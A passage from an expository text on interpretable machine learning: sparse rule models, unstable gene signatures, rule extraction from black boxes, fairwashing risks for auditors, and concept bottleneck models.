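| Twitter activity | 49,990 | 1,050 | 95.8% | 96.2% | 15 | Limit |
| Tom's Hardware forum | 28,170 | 830 | 96.9% | 97.6% | 4 | Limit |
| Radar signals | 350 | 564 | 88.9% | 90.9% | 5.5 | 15 seconds |
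| Credit cards | 30,000 | 334 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 4 | Limit |
| Census income | 32,560 | 262 | 75.5% | 84.4% | 51.5 | Limit |
| Diabetes | 760 | 134 | 73.6% | 76.1% | 9 | Limit |

A rule with four conditions that matches a random forest on 30,000 credit-card customers would be an excellent result for the bank. The census rule fails because it has over 50 conditions and does no better than predicting a low income for everyone.

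Malioutov and Meel write that their method can handle thousands of features, but the widest dataset they report has 1,050. Even that dataset had fewer than 1,050 original measurements, because they turned each numerical measurement into as many as 20 yes-or-no features. On five of the nine datasets, the solver ran out of time and returned the best rule it had found, which may not be the best possible. Search time doesn't depend only on the number of features. The radar data had four times as many features as the diabetes data but took less time, 15 seconds. The diabetes data had more cases and were harder to classify, which probably made it harder to prove that no better rule existed.

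### Choosing the features first

Jaakkola and colleagues avoid the difficult search by choosing features with simple statistics before they build the rule:

1. Turn each numerical feature into a yes-or-no feature by asking whether it is above the median.
2. Use standard statistical tests to pick the feature most closely related to the outcome, then the best two, and so on up to ten.
3. For each set, look at every combination of answers and predict the class that was more common among training cases with that combination.
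4. Keep the smallest set whose accuracy on held-out cases is within one percentage point of the best.
5. Write the result as a logical formula and simplify it.

Ten yes-or-no features have at most 1,024 combinations, so step 3 is quick and always finds the most accurate formula for the chosen features on the training data. Every run, including one with 423,680 cases, took less than an hour per split of the data on a laptop.

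The formulas used an average of 1.0 to 7.5 features, depending on the dataset, and averaged fewer than four on eight of the 13 datasets. The table gives accuracy on four medical datasets. XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees.

| Dataset | Candidate features | Features used | Formula | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 9 | 3.8 | 95.9% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
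| Heart disease | 25 | 3.9 | 81.2% | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| Hepatitis | 74 | 2.7 | 80.7% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Colon tissue | 5,997 | 2.1 | 80.6% | 83.9% | 72.6% |

For the colon data, the usual formula was that one gene or another is active in a certain way. It used two of 5,997 candidate features and did nearly as well as a random forest. But the dataset has only about 60 samples, so the difference amounts to two patients. On larger datasets, the formulas sometimes lost much more accuracy. A formula for road accidents, with 324 candidate features, reached 73.2%, while the black-box models averaged 83.2%.

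The tests in step 2 examine each feature separately, so they can miss two features that are useful only together. According to one passage in the paper, Jaakkola and colleagues chose among three statistical tests by accuracy on the test data, which would make the results look slightly too good, but in their step-by-step description they use separate validation data.

### Many equally good choices

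Five of the ten training runs produced the hepatitis formula in the paper, and the other five produced different formulas. The paper's formula was between 61.5% and 92.3% accurate, depending on the test group.

This is normal when features overlap. Suppose five quantities determine whether people repay, and the bank records each of them in ten almost identical ways. Then 100,000 (10⁵) sets of five features predict about equally well, and small chance differences in the training data determine which one a program returns. The L1 penalty doesn't help, because if two features are exact copies, it is the same whether one has a weight of 0.4 and the other zero, or each has 0.2.

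Breast-cancer research provides the best-documented example. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues ranked thousands of genes by how closely their activity in a tumour correlated with the patient's outcome, and used the top 70 to predict whether the cancer would spread within five years. They developed the list on 78 patients, and it became a commercial test called MammaPrint. Other groups published their own lists, but the lists had hardly any genes in common. *Pathway analysis of gene signatures predicting metastasis of node-negative primary breast cancer* compared five published lists and found no gene common to all five.

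The groups had used different patients and laboratory methods, which might have explained the differences. To rule this out, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, repeated the same analysis on different subsets of 96 patients from van 't Veer's data. Any two subsets of 77 shared at least 58 patients, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When the researchers drew patients with replacement, to imitate new groups of patients more closely, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

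They also built classifiers from lower-ranked genes, using the original training patients. Seven other sets of 70 genes, including those ranked 701 to 770, predicted as well as the top 70.

They found 1,234 genes related to survival, many with similar correlations. The important ones had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, but in groups of 77 patients, a gene's measured correlation typically varies by about 0.1 from one group to the next. A gene near the top of the list in one group can therefore rank far lower in another.

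### How many patients a stable list needs

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that gene lists from two breast-cancer studies would typically share half their genes only if each study had several thousand patients. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested this by combining eight studies with 1,372 usable samples. He repeatedly drew groups of patients, made a list of 100 genes from each group and compared the lists. He also compared the predictions of classifiers trained on different groups.

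| Patients per group | Genes in common | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% | 83.3% |
| 300 | – | 94.6% |
| 500 | – | 96.5% |
| 600 | 16.6% | – |

Kim considers the 16.6% close to the 2006 forecast of 20% for 500 to 800 patients. But two random groups of 600 from the same 1,372 patients share about 262, so studies with no patients in common would probably agree less.

The predictions became stable much sooner than the lists. Kim concludes that a few hundred patients may be enough if doctors care only about the prediction. However, his classifiers all came from one procedure and one pool of patients. *Comparison of prognostic gene expression signatures for breast cancer* (Haibe-Kains, Desmedt and colleagues, 2008) applied three published signatures to 198 new patients. All three agreed on only 135 of them, or 68%, so a patient's treatment could depend on which test her hospital used.

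Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, found that complex feature selection methods generally did no better than simple ones on breast-cancer data, and that combining the selections from many runs generally didn't help. A method can also be perfectly stable but useless, for example if it always picks the first 70 genes in alphabetical order.

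### The chosen features are not the causes

If the bank's classifier uses only three of the 300 features, the other 297 have no influence on its decisions. We can be more certain of this than of any post-hoc explanation. But the model doesn't show why people repay their loans. If it uses the number of bank accounts because wealthier people tend to have more, Ana could get approved by opening two more accounts without becoming any more likely to repay.

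*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compared 47 published gene signatures with random sets of the same number of genes. Eleven were less closely related to breast cancer survival than the typical random set, and only 18 did better than 95% of the random sets.

Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer*, went further with 48 signatures. They removed each signature's genes, then all genes involved in the same biological processes, and still found many sets among the remaining genes that predicted outcomes just as well. They conclude that the signatures are of no use for revealing causes. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a gene can help cause cancer even if others predict it equally well. But they did establish that good predictions are not evidence that the chosen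 genes matter biologically.

### Letting experts choose

Defenders of small models can argue that this abundance is an advantage. If thousands of small models are about equally accurate, the bank's experts can choose one that makes sense to them, perhaps one that uses income instead of postcode. Babbar and colleagues extended SPLIT to find large sets of nearly optimal trees (Rashomon sets), which could give experts such a choice. Malioutov and Meel's method lets users state their preferences in advance by penalizing some features less than others.

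Experts could hardly compare thousands of black boxes by reading them, which is a good reason to prefer small models. Comparison by experts works best when they have a definite reason to reject a feature, such as a legal ban or a measurement they know to be unreliable.

It works less well for finding causes, because people can think of a sensible explanation for many different lists of features. Ein-Dor and colleagues found well-known cancer genes in their seven alternative sets, so an oncologist who saw only one set might have been satisfied. A bank could also choose the model that looks best to a regulator. Since equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, the experts' choice may determine whether Ana gets her loan.

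Experts can learn more by comparing the good models than by picking one. If every accurate tree uses late payments, the bank probably can't predict repayment well without them. If half the trees use account age and the other half use the number of accounts, neither is essential.

### Simple rules first, then a black box

The bank may find that no small model is accurate enough for all applicants. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a hybrid in which a short rule list classifies the cases it can and passes the rest to a black box. In the paper's mammogram example, one rule classifies a growth as benign if it is round and has a clear border. Three such rules classify 63% of cases, and a neural network handles the rest.

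Their algorithm builds the list one rule at a time. Each time, it picks the rule with the lowest share of mistakes among those that apply to enough of the remaining training cases, then sets aside the cases that rule decides. Later rules therefore tend to be less accurate. If the best possible list has *k* rules, decides a share *c* of cases and is wrong in a share *b* of those, the algorithm's list is guaranteed to have at most 4*k* rules, decide a share of at least *c*/2 and be wrong in a share of at most 4*b* of the cases it decides.

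That is a loose guarantee. If the best list decided 80% of applicants with 5% mistakes, the bank would be guaranteed only a list that decides 40% with 20% mistakes. The algorithm also has to check every candidate rule at each step, and with 300 yes-or-no features and up to three conditions per rule, there are about 36 million candidates.

In practice, the method did much better than the guarantee. Across 13 datasets, the rules decided a mean of 68.6% of cases and a median of 80.1%. Frost and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.2 percentage points compared with the black box alone, though their table suggests about 0.3.

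| Dataset | Features | Black box alone | Hybrid | Decided by rules | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | 17 | 72.3% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 28 |
| COMPAS | 12 | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.9% | 15 |
| Spam | 57 | 95.6% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 20 |
| Mushrooms | 113 | 100% | 100% | 26.5% | 1 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 82.1% | 81.9% | 12.4% | 1 |

The loss is small partly because Frost and colleagues added rules only while the error on validation data stayed within half a percentage point of the black box's. Coverage is therefore the more informative result. It ranged from 99.9% on the credit data to 12.4% on the heart data, where the black box still classified seven patients in eight. No dataset had more than 113 features.

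A rule that comes late in the list can also be hard to explain. If rule 15 leads to Ana's refusal, the full reason includes the fact that none of the first 14 applied to her. When only refusals need explaining, Frost and colleagues avoid this by making every rule in the list lead to a refusal. Each rule is then a sufficient reason by itself, so Ana needs to hear only the one that applies to her.

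Applicants whom the black box refuses still get no such reason. Simple rules could not decide their cases accurately, so they may need an explanation more than anyone else. Frost and colleagues accept that a hybrid may be unsuitable where regulators require an explanation for everyone.

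## Extracting rules from a black box

Instead of using a hybrid, the bank could let the black box decide every case and extract rules from it afterwards. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect cases, such as past applications. Their true outcomes don't matter.
2. Run the black box on them and record its decisions.
3. Train a decision tree or a set of rules to predict those decisions.
4. Measure fidelity on cases that played no part in the training.

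The surrogate should copy the black box's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. If the black box rejects reliable customers because they recently changed jobs, the bank wants to see a rule that rejects them for the same reason.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik introduced an early version, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It addresses a common weakness of decision trees, which is that few cases remain near the bottom. If 1,000 cases enter a balanced tree, only about 31 are left on each branch after five questions, too few to choose the sixth question well. TREPAN can generate more cases and has the neural network label them, so it uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. It draws each feature of these artificial cases separately, so, like LIME, it can produce applicants who could not exist.

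TREPAN next expands whichever branch has the highest value of

$$\text{share of cases that reach the branch} \times (1 - \text{fidelity on the branch})$$

Suppose 40% of applicants reach one branch, where the tree has 90% fidelity, and 5% reach another, where it has only 50%. Multiplying each branch's share of applicants by its rate of disagreement with the black box gives 0.04 and 0.025, so TREPAN expands the larger branch first, although the tree does no better than chance on the smaller one. This is the right way to raise overall fidelity, but if the tree has a maximum size, TREPAN may never expand the smaller branch.

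Each question can also combine several conditions, such as whether at least two of three hold. Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets and limited each tree to 15 questions. The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard method that learns a tree directly from the true outcomes.

| Dataset | Features | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
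| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Votes in Congress | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| Promoters in DNA | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |

The trees TREPAN extracted were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, and most were not much harder to read. On the protein data, TREPAN's tree had 10 questions with 36 conditions in total, while C4.5's had 155 questions.

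Fidelity was lower on the two wider datasets, where the tree disagreed with the network more often than the network was wrong. On the promoter data, the two disagreed in 14.3% of cases, and the network misclassified 9.4%. A biologist who found a strange rule in that tree could not tell whether it came from the network or from the extraction. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that describing some networks faithfully may require very large trees.

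### A rule for one case or for a chosen group

Ana needs only a rule that covers her own refusal. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018 as a successor to LIME, searches for such a rule. *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for High Dimensional Datasets* (Karim, Shajalal and colleagues, 2022) explains that Anchors adds conditions one at a time and checks the rule's estimated precision against a threshold. Precision is the share of cases meeting the conditions that get the same decision from the black box. If the black box refuses 80% of applicants with two late payments, and 96% of those who also spend 30% of their income on debts, a rule with both conditions would pass a threshold of 95%.

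Such a rule is close to a probabilistic sufficient reason, so it can be just as long. In the earlier majority vote over 301 features, a rule with 95% precision needs 28 conditions.

A doctor or a loan officer may want to know how the black box treats a particular group. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, a method for this purpose that writes rules on two levels. The outer level defines groups, such as smokers who don't exercise, and the inner level describes how the black box decides within each group. Users can choose which features define the groups. MUSE then searches for a small set of short rules that agree with the black box and seldom overlap. The experiments limited it to at most 20 rules and five groups.

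Lakkaraju and colleagues used MUSE to explain a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. The rules agreed with the network about 80% of the time when they averaged ten conditions each, while the other methods needed at least 20 conditions to do as well. The researchers then asked people, for example, whether a 65-year-old woman would certainly count as healthy.

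| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, groups chosen to fit the question | 98.3% | 78 |
| MUSE, groups chosen automatically | 94.5% | 160 |
| Interpretable decision sets | 89.2% | 231 |
| Bayesian decision lists | 83.7% | 369 |

Choosing the groups to fit the question apparently saved a lot of time, though only 11 people tested the first version and 33 were split among the other three. Answers were also graded against the rules rather than the network, so someone could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever the rules are wrong.

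### What 95% fidelity can hide

If the bank extracts a rule set that agrees with its black box on 95% of 10,000 applications, the rules give a different decision from the black box for 500 applicants, who may have a lot in common.

| Applications | Number | Rules agree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear approvals and refusals | 9,000 | 8,950 | 99.4% |
| Close to the cut-off | 1,000 | 550 | 55.0% |
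| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95.0% |

This pattern is plausible because a small error in the surrogate can change a decision only when the black box's score is close to the cut-off. Applicants near the cut-off are also the most likely to contest a refusal and the hardest for a loan officer to judge, but for them the rules predict the black box's decision barely better than a coin toss would.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity without revealing any of the black box's mistakes. If the black box is right 95% of the time, a surrogate that is always right has 95% fidelity. The bank should therefore calculate fidelity separately for the cases it cares about, including refusals, decisions near the cut-off and decisions that turned out to be wrong.

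### Rules for thousands of features

Text shows why faithful rules can become so numerous. Suppose a spam filter blocks messages that contain any of several hundred suspicious words, and each word appears in 1% of spam messages, independently of the others. If each rule mentions one word, *k* rules cover a share of

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

of the spam. Covering half of it takes 69 rules, and covering 90% takes 230. Each rule is as short as a rule can be, but nobody would call the whole set simple. A method that considers only common conditions would not solve this. MUSE, for example, ignored any condition that held for less than 1% of cases, so it would miss words just slightly rarer than these. (Rules about groups of words can cover more messages each.)

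Karim and colleagues tried to avoid long rules by discarding most of the features before deriving any rules. They trained a neural network on all the features, ranked them by the attention the network assigned to them, trained a surrogate on the top-ranked ones, and derived rules from the surrogate. The table shows the reported fidelity of the rules and the network's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

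| Dataset | Features | Network's F1 score | Fidelity, rules from a single tree | Fidelity, rules from the best ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour types | 20,531 | 0.93 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Indoor location | 523 | 0.92 | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| Health advice | 123 | 0.93 | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.90 | 90.2% | 94.4% |

By Karim and colleagues' formula, fidelity is how often the rules agree with the surrogate, not with the network. If the surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of tumours, rules with 91.3% fidelity to the surrogate might match the network on only 81.3%. So rules may not describe a network with 20,531 inputs as well as they describe one with 54, even though the fidelity scores are similar.

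The surrogate also learned from the true outcomes instead of the network's predictions, so it is a second classifier built on the features important to the network's predictions. It may be useful as a classifier, but it won't necessarily repeat the network's mistakes.

Karim and colleagues compare the surrogate with the network using R², the share of variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. It ranged from 86% to 94%. R² is a strange measure for 33 tumour types because it treats the types as numbers on a scale, so confusing type 1 with type 33 counts as a much larger error than confusing it with type 2. On the location data, the single tree's R² and its fidelity are both 86.16, with the same standard deviation, which would be very unlikely for two different measures. There is also some doubt about which model produced the best results. An anonymised draft of the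 paper, *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for high-dimensional Datasets* (2024), attributes them to extremely randomised trees, while the conference version attributes the same figures to XGBoost.

Neither version reports the number of rules or how many conditions they contain, although both warn that long rule lists are hard to read. The results therefore don't show that short, faithful rules exist for data with thousands of features.

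### Explaining only the confident predictions

Another way to keep the rules short is to explain fewer decisions. *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions* (Yao, Levi and colleagues, 2025) looks for simple descriptions of the cases that a black box scores highest, such as the patients with the highest predicted risk of developing diabetes. The method ranks all cases by predicted probability and searches for rules that cover a chosen share of them, 10% or 20%, with the highest possible average rank.

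If the rules cover 10% of patients, a perfect set of rules would pick exactly the top tenth, whose average position is the 95th percentile. A random selection would average the 50th. Across six datasets, lists of up to five rules with up to four conditions each got about 93% of the way from random to perfect. With a 10% target, that is roughly the 92nd percentile.

Adding conditions to a rule makes it more precise, but the rule then applies to fewer cases. On the diabetes data, the best rule with two conditions, heart disease and high cholesterol, covered 7% of patients, who averaged the 90th percentile. The best rule with four conditions reached the 96th percentile but covered only 3%. It would take about seven rules that narrow to cover a fifth of all patients, even if they never overlapped.

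Yao and colleagues also tried checklists, such as having at least five of seven risk factors. These did almost as well as the rule lists and are much more compact. A five-of-seven checklist replaces 21 separate rules, one for each way to choose five factors. (The paper says 14.)

The datasets had 14 to 54 features, so this test did not cover data with hundreds. The method also leaves out uncertain cases by design. The bank could use it to learn which applicants its model rates as safest or riskiest, but would learn nothing about those near the cut-off, where the rules in the earlier example failed.

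### Faithful rules that leave out race

A surrogate can also agree with the black box on nearly every case and still use different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such a surrogate could lead people to trust a black box they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use past jail time and failures to appear in court.

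Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, which the students didn't want, and neither of the features they did want. The model was a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and treat it as a black box for the rest. They also produced three surrogates with very similar fidelity. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

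| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. Participants had also read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes. Their comments confirmed that they had mostly looked for race and gender.

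The last set of rules treats 98.2% of defendants exactly as the model does, which gives anyone who cares only about results some reason to judge the two almost alike. But the remaining 1.8% may be the defendants for whom race made the difference, and in many settings using race at all is wrong, whatever the effect.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect fidelity would not help. If two features always have the same value, a model can use the forbidden one and its explanation the permitted one, and they will never disagree. They also give a bound for less extreme cases. Suppose the best unrestricted rules disagree with the black box on 1% of cases, a complex model without the forbidden features could imitate the black box with 1% disagreement, and banning those features from the rules that describe this second model costs another 1%. The misleading rules then disagree with the black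 box on at most

$$1\% + 2 \times 1\% + 1\% = 4\%$$

of cases. The second number is the important one for high-dimensional data. With 300 features, the bank can probably reconstruct gender quite well from the others, so explanations that hide it are likely to be very faithful.

As a safeguard, Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting users query the black box. They gave six other participants access to MUSE, which could show separate rules for each race or gender, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the method works only if users think of the right question and someone honest runs the software. Lakkaraju and Bastani also recommend causal explanations. A simple check would be to change only a defendant's race and run the model again. This would detect a model that uses race directly, but not one that relies on a substitute such as postcode.

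### Rule lists that make an unfair model look fair

A dishonest bank could choose a surrogate that makes its black box look fair. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants belong to a minority. The black box approves 1,000 of them (50%) and 6,000 of the other 8,000 (75%). A surrogate that approves another 500 minority applicants, and otherwise agrees with the black box, approves 75% of both groups. It has 95% fidelity but hides the black box's gap of 25 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

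Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to produce such surrogates automatically. Their program searches for rule lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where *K* is the number of rules and unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A larger β makes the rule lists fairer and usually less faithful. The program returns many lists, and the user picks the most convenient one. Aïvodji and colleagues applied it to two random forests and chose the most faithful list with at most half the original gap.

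| Prediction | Groups | Black box's gap | Rule list's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men and women | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Rearrest | Black and white defendants | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The second rule list disagrees with the black box in a quarter of cases, so a careful auditor might have rejected it. Explanations of single decisions were much easier to manipulate. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had predicted to have low incomes. In each case, the model had treated men and women with records similar to hers differently. For every woman, the program found a rule list that gave the same prediction but showed no gap between men and women with similar records. A woman who complained could therefore receive an explanation that was correct about her result but concealed the unfairness she was complaining about.

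The first study left open whether auditors could catch such surrogates by testing them on new people, since fidelity was slightly lower there. In a follow-up, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this on four datasets and found that fidelity to the black box was about as high for new people as for those the surrogate was built to convince. The surrogates even agreed about as well with other black boxes. Surrogates at most half as unfair as the black box had more than 90% fidelity on three datasets and more than 81% on the fourth, only slightly less than surrogates with no fairness constraint. (On one of the four, credit-card defaults, the black boxes' approval gap was only two or three points to begin with, so there was little to hide.)

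They therefore propose reporting the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. In the bank's example, surrogates with at least 95% fidelity can show any gap from zero to 25 points or more. An auditor who knew this would ignore the bank's claim that its chosen rules are fair.

If the auditor can run the black box, it is easier to find the gap by comparing its approval rates for the two groups directly, without a surrogate. But the bank might cheat here too. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a biased classifier recognises an auditor's artificial test cases and passes them to a harmless classifier. The overview argues that any post-hoc explanation can offer only limited guarantees against such manipulation, although audits based on explanations can still be useful.

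An auditor can make this kind of cheating harder by getting data from a source the bank does not control. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the answers a company gives auditors with a second, trusted source, even if the two don't match perfectly. For a bank, the second source might be the decision letters that real applicants received.

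### Whether to keep the black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin objected to surrogates in general. If an explanation agreed with the black box everywhere, it would be the same model, and the bank could use it instead of the original. If it agrees only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people can't trust either the explanations or the black box.

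The first half of this argument suggests using the extracted rules themselves to make decisions. Fidelity then no longer matters, because the rules aren't being used to describe another model. On the heart data, Craven and Shavlik's extracted tree was 2.7 points less accurate than the network but 10.8 points more accurate than the tree that C4.5 learned directly. A hospital might well accept the 2.7-point loss for a model its doctors can read.

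Rules extracted from a black box can be useful even when they are unreliable, provided the reader can check them. Suppose one extracted rule is to refuse anyone whose account is less than six months old. A developer can take 200 refused applicants with new accounts, enter a higher account age for each, and run the black box again. If many of the refusals become approvals, account age does affect the black box's decisions, even if the rules are wrong about 500 other people. If nothing changes, the rule probably reflects another feature correlated with account age. A developer can't test every combination of 300 features, so even unreliable rules can save a lot of work by suggesting what to test first.

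An auditor can also use the rules to look for problems, but not to show that there are none. Participants in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study wrongly took the absence of race from the rules as evidence that the model didn't use race. Unlike the developer and the auditor, Ana can't run the black box, so before the bank gives her a reason from a surrogate, it should check on the black box that changing the listed features would change her result.

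## Replacing many features with fewer named concepts

An extracted rule is of little use if it applies to few people. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research that predicted personal traits from the Facebook pages people like. The data covered 55,814 pages, and the average user liked 170 of them, so only 0.3% of users liked the average page. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, but a rule about that page can't explain the predictions for the great majority of users, who never liked it.

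Dropping most of the pages would simplify the model, but according to research that Ramon and colleagues review, it also makes predictions from this kind of data less accurate. They therefore keep the black-box model unchanged and explain it using metafeatures, which are groups of related features treated as one, such as all pages about cooking. If a group contains 500 pages, each liked by 0.3% of users independently of the others, 78% of users like at least one of them. In practice, users who like one page in a group are more likely to like others in it, so the true share would be lower, but still far above 0.3%.

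### Making the groups

People can make the groups by hand. Ramon and colleagues had ready-made categories for only two of their nine datasets, 50 for Facebook pages and 18 for films. For all nine, they also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds features that tend to occur together. Let *X* be a table with one row per user and one column per page. The method looks for two smaller tables, without negative numbers, that minimise

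$$\lVert X - UW \rVert^2$$

*U* describes how strongly each user is connected to each of *k* groups, and *W* does the same for each page. Ramon and colleagues put each page into the group where it has the largest weight, then calculated the share of each user's likes in each group. Someone with 170 likes, 17 of them in the cooking group, gets a value of 10% for cooking. The method doesn't name the groups, so a person has to read the pages with the largest weights in each group and choose a name.

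Finally, they trained a decision tree of at most 32 rules, each with up to five conditions, to imitate the black box using these shares. For a model that predicts gender from Facebook likes, one rule predicts "female" if less than 2% of a person's likes are in "female media", less than 6% are in "cooking" and more than 11% are in "interior design".

### How well rules about groups imitate a black box

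The table shows the fidelity of the rules when the black box is a logistic regression. The third column is roughly the fidelity of a surrogate that always gives the more common answer.

| Data | Features | Always the same answer | Rules on single features | Rules on groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (small set) | 1,682 | 71.1% | 72.4% | 75.3% |
| Films (large set) | 3,883 | 71.7% | 75.5% | 78.9% |
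| Airline tweets | 5,183 | 83.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Facebook likes | 5,357 | 67.6% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo films | 11,915 | 71.1% | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Supermarket purchases | 23,719 | 54.8% | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| News posts | 41,356 | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| Dating profiles | 166,353 | 55.5% | 77.2% | 94.5% |
| Flickr photos | 190,991 | 63.1% | 63.2% | 83.7% |

Groups raised fidelity by a statistically significant 6.05 percentage points on average. But the dating and Flickr data accounted for most of that, and the median gain was only about three points. On Flickr, rules about single features did no better than calling every photo unpopular. The results were similar when the black box was a random forest.

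A 2020 version of the study was more favourable to groups. It reported that groups reduced the shortfall from 100% by 18.08% for fidelity, 20.15% for accuracy and 17.73% for stability, all statistically significant. (Raising fidelity from 75% to 80%, for example, reduces the shortfall by a fifth.) In the final results, the gains in accuracy and stability were no longer significant across the nine datasets. The abstract of the published article, *Can Metafeatures Help Improve Explanations of Prediction Models* (2024), names only fidelity as the key finding.

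Ramon and colleagues measured stability by training trees on ten resamples of the data and comparing the features they used. For two trees with feature sets *A* and *B*, the score is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one tree uses income, debts and late payments, and another uses income, debts and account age, they share two of the four features used between them, so their overlap score is 0.5. Grouping features adds a source of instability because a new sample can change the groups as well as the rules. When the researchers kept the groups fixed, stability increased. Using more groups generally made the rules less stable, while fidelity usually rose at first and then fell.

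Hand-made categories are easier to understand, but they were less faithful. Rules based on them reached 77.7% on the Facebook data, between the scores of the other two methods. On the film data they reached 71.5%, about the same as predicting that everyone is a man.

For the dating data, a simpler solution is to replace the black box with a small decision tree on single features, which predicted users' gender with 94.4% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the black box.

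Ramon and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations on people. They assumed the groups would make sense to readers and left that question to later research.

### Models that decide from concepts

The black box in these experiments still gives every page its own weight. If two cooking pages have opposite weights, a rule based on cooking can be wrong for people who like only one of them. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because it predicts from the concepts.

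Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, describe the usual design for images. A neural network first turns a photograph into a list of numbers *z*. One layer converts these into a score for each named concept, such as the colour of a bird's beak, and a second layer converts the concept scores into a score for each class:

$$g = W_c\, z, \qquad \hat{y} = W_F\, g + b$$

The second step is a weighted sum, so people can read it like the bank's formula. They can also correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) show a skin lesion that their model misdiagnosed after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero produced the right diagnosis.

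This works only if each score contains what its name describes and nothing else. Suppose the bank's two concepts are "high income" and "low debts". Two applicants with the same true answers to both should get the same decision. But the scores are numbers, such as 0.81 and 0.84, and training can use the small differences to pass on information about late payments. The bank would then refuse people for paying late while its explanation mentioned only income and debts. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as any accuracy above the best that a model could achieve from the true concepts:

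$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy from true concepts},\; 0)$$

Correcting a leaky model can make its decisions worse. If a loan officer changes 0.81 to 1 because Ana's income is high, the model loses the information about late payments that was hidden in the 0.81.

### Random words as concepts

A network with enough concepts can be just as accurate when the concepts' names are meaningless. Suppose a bank's network uses only income and debts, and the bank creates two meaningless concepts, A = income + debts and B = income − debts. The final layer can recover income as (A + B)/2 and debts as (A − B)/2, so it can make exactly the same decisions as before, whatever the bank calls A and B.

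Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. If the network produces *d* numbers and the model has *k* random concepts, the expected squared error in copying a linear classifier with weights *w* is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \;\text{ for } k < d, \qquad 0 \;\text{ for } k \ge d$$

where λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest variance of the network's numbers in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as numbers. De Santis and colleagues cite experiments in which about half as many were enough for random words to match carefully chosen concepts. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model with hundreds of concepts uses them as named.

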